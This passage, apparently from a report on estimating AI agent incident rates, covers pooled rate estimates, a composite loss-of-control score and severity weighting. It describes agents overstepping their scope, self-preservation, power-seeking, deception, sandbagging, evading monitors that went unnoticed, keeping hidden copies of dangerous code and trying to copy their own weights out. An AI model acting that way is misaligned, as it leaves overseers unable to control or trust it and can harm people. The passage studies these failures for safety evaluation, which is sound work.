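| 1 | 20 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5% | 4.7% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0.2% |

The estimates for the two tasks with 20 runs move most of the way to the group average, while those for the tasks with 1,000 runs hardly move. If the rates differed much more from task to task, α and β would be smaller and each task's own results would count for more. With α = 0.1 and β = 4.9, the group average is still 2%, but one event in 20 runs gives an estimate of 4.4%.

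Pooling also narrows the uncertainty. For the task with no events in 20 runs, the upper bound is 14% from its own results and 3.9% with the shared distribution. Without pooling, an evaluator would need about 75 runs of that task with no events to get the bound down to 3.9%.

All of this gain comes from assuming that the task resembles the others. Suppose an operator adds an impossible task, on which the agent oversteps 30% of the time, to a group of ordinary ones. There is a 49% chance that two runs of it produce no event, in which case the model would estimate the task's risk at 2%. Enough runs would correct this estimate, but pooling is most attractive when there are too few.

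The analyst can reduce the problem by giving each kind of task its own average. Dividing tasks by feasibility would be sensible, since Davidovich and colleagues' agents ran into barriers far more often on tasks with no permitted solution. But the analyst must know which tasks are impossible and have seen some of the dangerous kind. The estimate for a new task also applies only if that task comes from the same population as the tested ones, and customers may well bring tasks from a different population.

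Pooling also can't combine rates that measure different things. The average of the four rates from the previous section (62%, 33%, 1.9% and 0%) is about 24%, and a hierarchical model would give a similar number with a wide margin of error. Either figure would mix changes to the environment with blocked actions and skipped code reviews, so it wouldn't be the rate of any particular event. Pooling works best within one organisation's tests, where the event, the attempt unit and the budget are the same throughout. It can't be used on incident registries without the number of runs behind each record.

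### A composite score for loss of control

Another approach is to measure the conditions for a failure instead of the failure itself. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw on theories of crime in which harmful conduct requires motive, ability and weak supervision. They gave 13 models 29 tests, each scored from 0 to 1, and grouped the results into three factors.

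| Factor | What the tests cover |
|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety) |
| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, cyberattack skills, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm |
| Monitoring evasion | Awareness of being monitored, hiding abilities, deception, persuasion and sabotage |

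The overall score is the product of the scores for motive, capability and monitoring evasion, so a model can't get a high score from capability alone. For example, a model with factor scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 would get about 0.10. The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

To test whether the score predicts failure, Huang and colleagues built 20 simulated scenarios with 20 cases each. The agent failed a case if it achieved the harmful goal and an older model, GPT-4.1, didn't notice when it read the record afterwards. Across the 13 models, the correlation between a model's overall score and its average failure rate was 0.84. When they compared scores and failure rates for each model in each scenario, the correlation was 0.57.

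In a straight-line fit, a correlation of 0.84 means that the score accounts for about 71% of the variation in failure rates between models, and 0.57 means about 32%. Some of the drop is probably noise, because each failure rate in the finer comparison comes from only 20 cases, which gives a failure rate of 32% a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The higher correlation is uncertain too. Its 95% interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.95 if the 13 models were fully independent, which they aren't, because five belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

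The result supports using the score to decide which models to examine first. The component tests require fewer resources than long simulations, and they can suggest why a model fails. For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability, but Gemini failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a difference in monitoring evasion.

The diagnosis also helped improve a model, Qwen3.5-27B, which initially failed 32% of cases. After training aimed at the motives on which it had scored worst, it failed 25%. Training on all five motives gave the same failure rate but reduced the model's general ability more. Without either kind of training, adding a monitor that was given the kinds of evasion to expect lowered the failure rate only from 32% to 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

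The correlation provides less evidence about real loss of control. Huang and colleagues built each scenario by combining one aspect from each factor, so the score and the outcome share ingredients by design. Some agents were also instructed to misbehave. One agent's standing instructions were to keep a hidden copy of dangerous code that it was supposed to delete. Keeping that copy would not be a control incident under the US definition, because the operator directed it. The study therefore partly measures how readily models follow harmful instructions, which may differ from how often they overstep unprompted. The models are also at least one generation behind the leading ones of late 2026.

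Even a perfect correlation with failure rates wouldn't make the composite score a probability. The correlation would still be 0.84 if every model had failed a tenth as often. Qwen3.5-27B failed 32% of cases although no model scored above 0.17, and the score isn't defined per attempt, run or hour. The product e = ab is the chance of an event because the attempt disposition and the boundary yield refer to the same attempts. But one factor in the composite score may come from answers to multiple-choice questions and another from debates with a second model, so multiplying them doesn't give a probability.

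Researchers could calibrate the score by fitting a curve from scores to failure rates on some models and checking its predictions on others. The curve would give a model's probability of failing similar simulations with a similar monitor. Predicting the failure rate in a real deployment would require failure rates from real deployments, which a common record is meant to provide.

### Adding minor and serious events

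Two agents with the same failure rate can do very different amounts of damage. A common way to account for this is to weight each event in proportion to its harm and add up the weights. The table compares two invented agents over the same number of runs.

| | Minor events | Serious events | Total if all events count equally | Total if a serious event counts 50 times | Total if a serious event counts 100 times |
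|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Agent B | 10 | 1 | 11 | 60 | 110 |

Agent B is worse only if one serious event is as bad as more than 90 minor ones. People can reasonably disagree about that, and publishing only a single total would hide the disagreement. Agent B's total is also very uncertain because it depends on one event. The expected number of serious events in a repeat of the test could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6, which puts the total in the last column between about 13 and 570.

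Evaluators rarely have the data to choose weights. Bouke's record has no field for severity, though it shows whether anyone recovered from the effect. Kumar and colleagues included fields for financial loss and reversibility but found too little information in public sources to analyse them. The US practices recommend severity scoring as part of preparing for incidents. If organisations used the same scale and published the scores, evaluators would start to get the data they need.

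Adding near misses to actual events can count the same risk twice. Suppose an operator's logs contain 1,000 blocked out-of-scope attempts and ten that took effect, each costing $1,000. The harm so far is $10,000. Under the same conditions, the operator would expect 1,010 attempts in the next period, with about 1% taking effect, so the forecast is also $10,000. If an analyst counted each blocked attempt as a hundredth of an effect and added these to the ten real ones, the total would be $20,000. This counts the risk twice because the operator already used the blocked attempts to forecast the number of attempts.

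Blocked attempts are still worth reporting separately, because they show how much the operator depends on the barrier. But near misses should be added together only if they could have led to similar harm. A blocked attempt to read a colleague's calendar and a blocked attempt to copy the model's own weights to an outside server are both near misses, but a reader would learn very little about either from a total of two. Kumar and colleagues cite a precedent in aviation, where NASA collects voluntary safety reports and states that they can't be used to estimate how often events happen overall or to establish a stable trend.

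Weighting fails for irreversible loss of control. Suppose such an event would cost $10 trillion. If each small out-of-scope effect had a one in 100 million chance of growing into one, that would add $100,000 to the effect's expected harm. A one in a trillion chance would add $10. No evidence shows which probability is closer to the truth, so a weighted total that included irreversible loss would mostly reflect the analyst's guess. An evaluator can instead publish minor and serious events side by side, each with the number of runs behind it, and report any estimate of irreversible loss separately with its assumptions.
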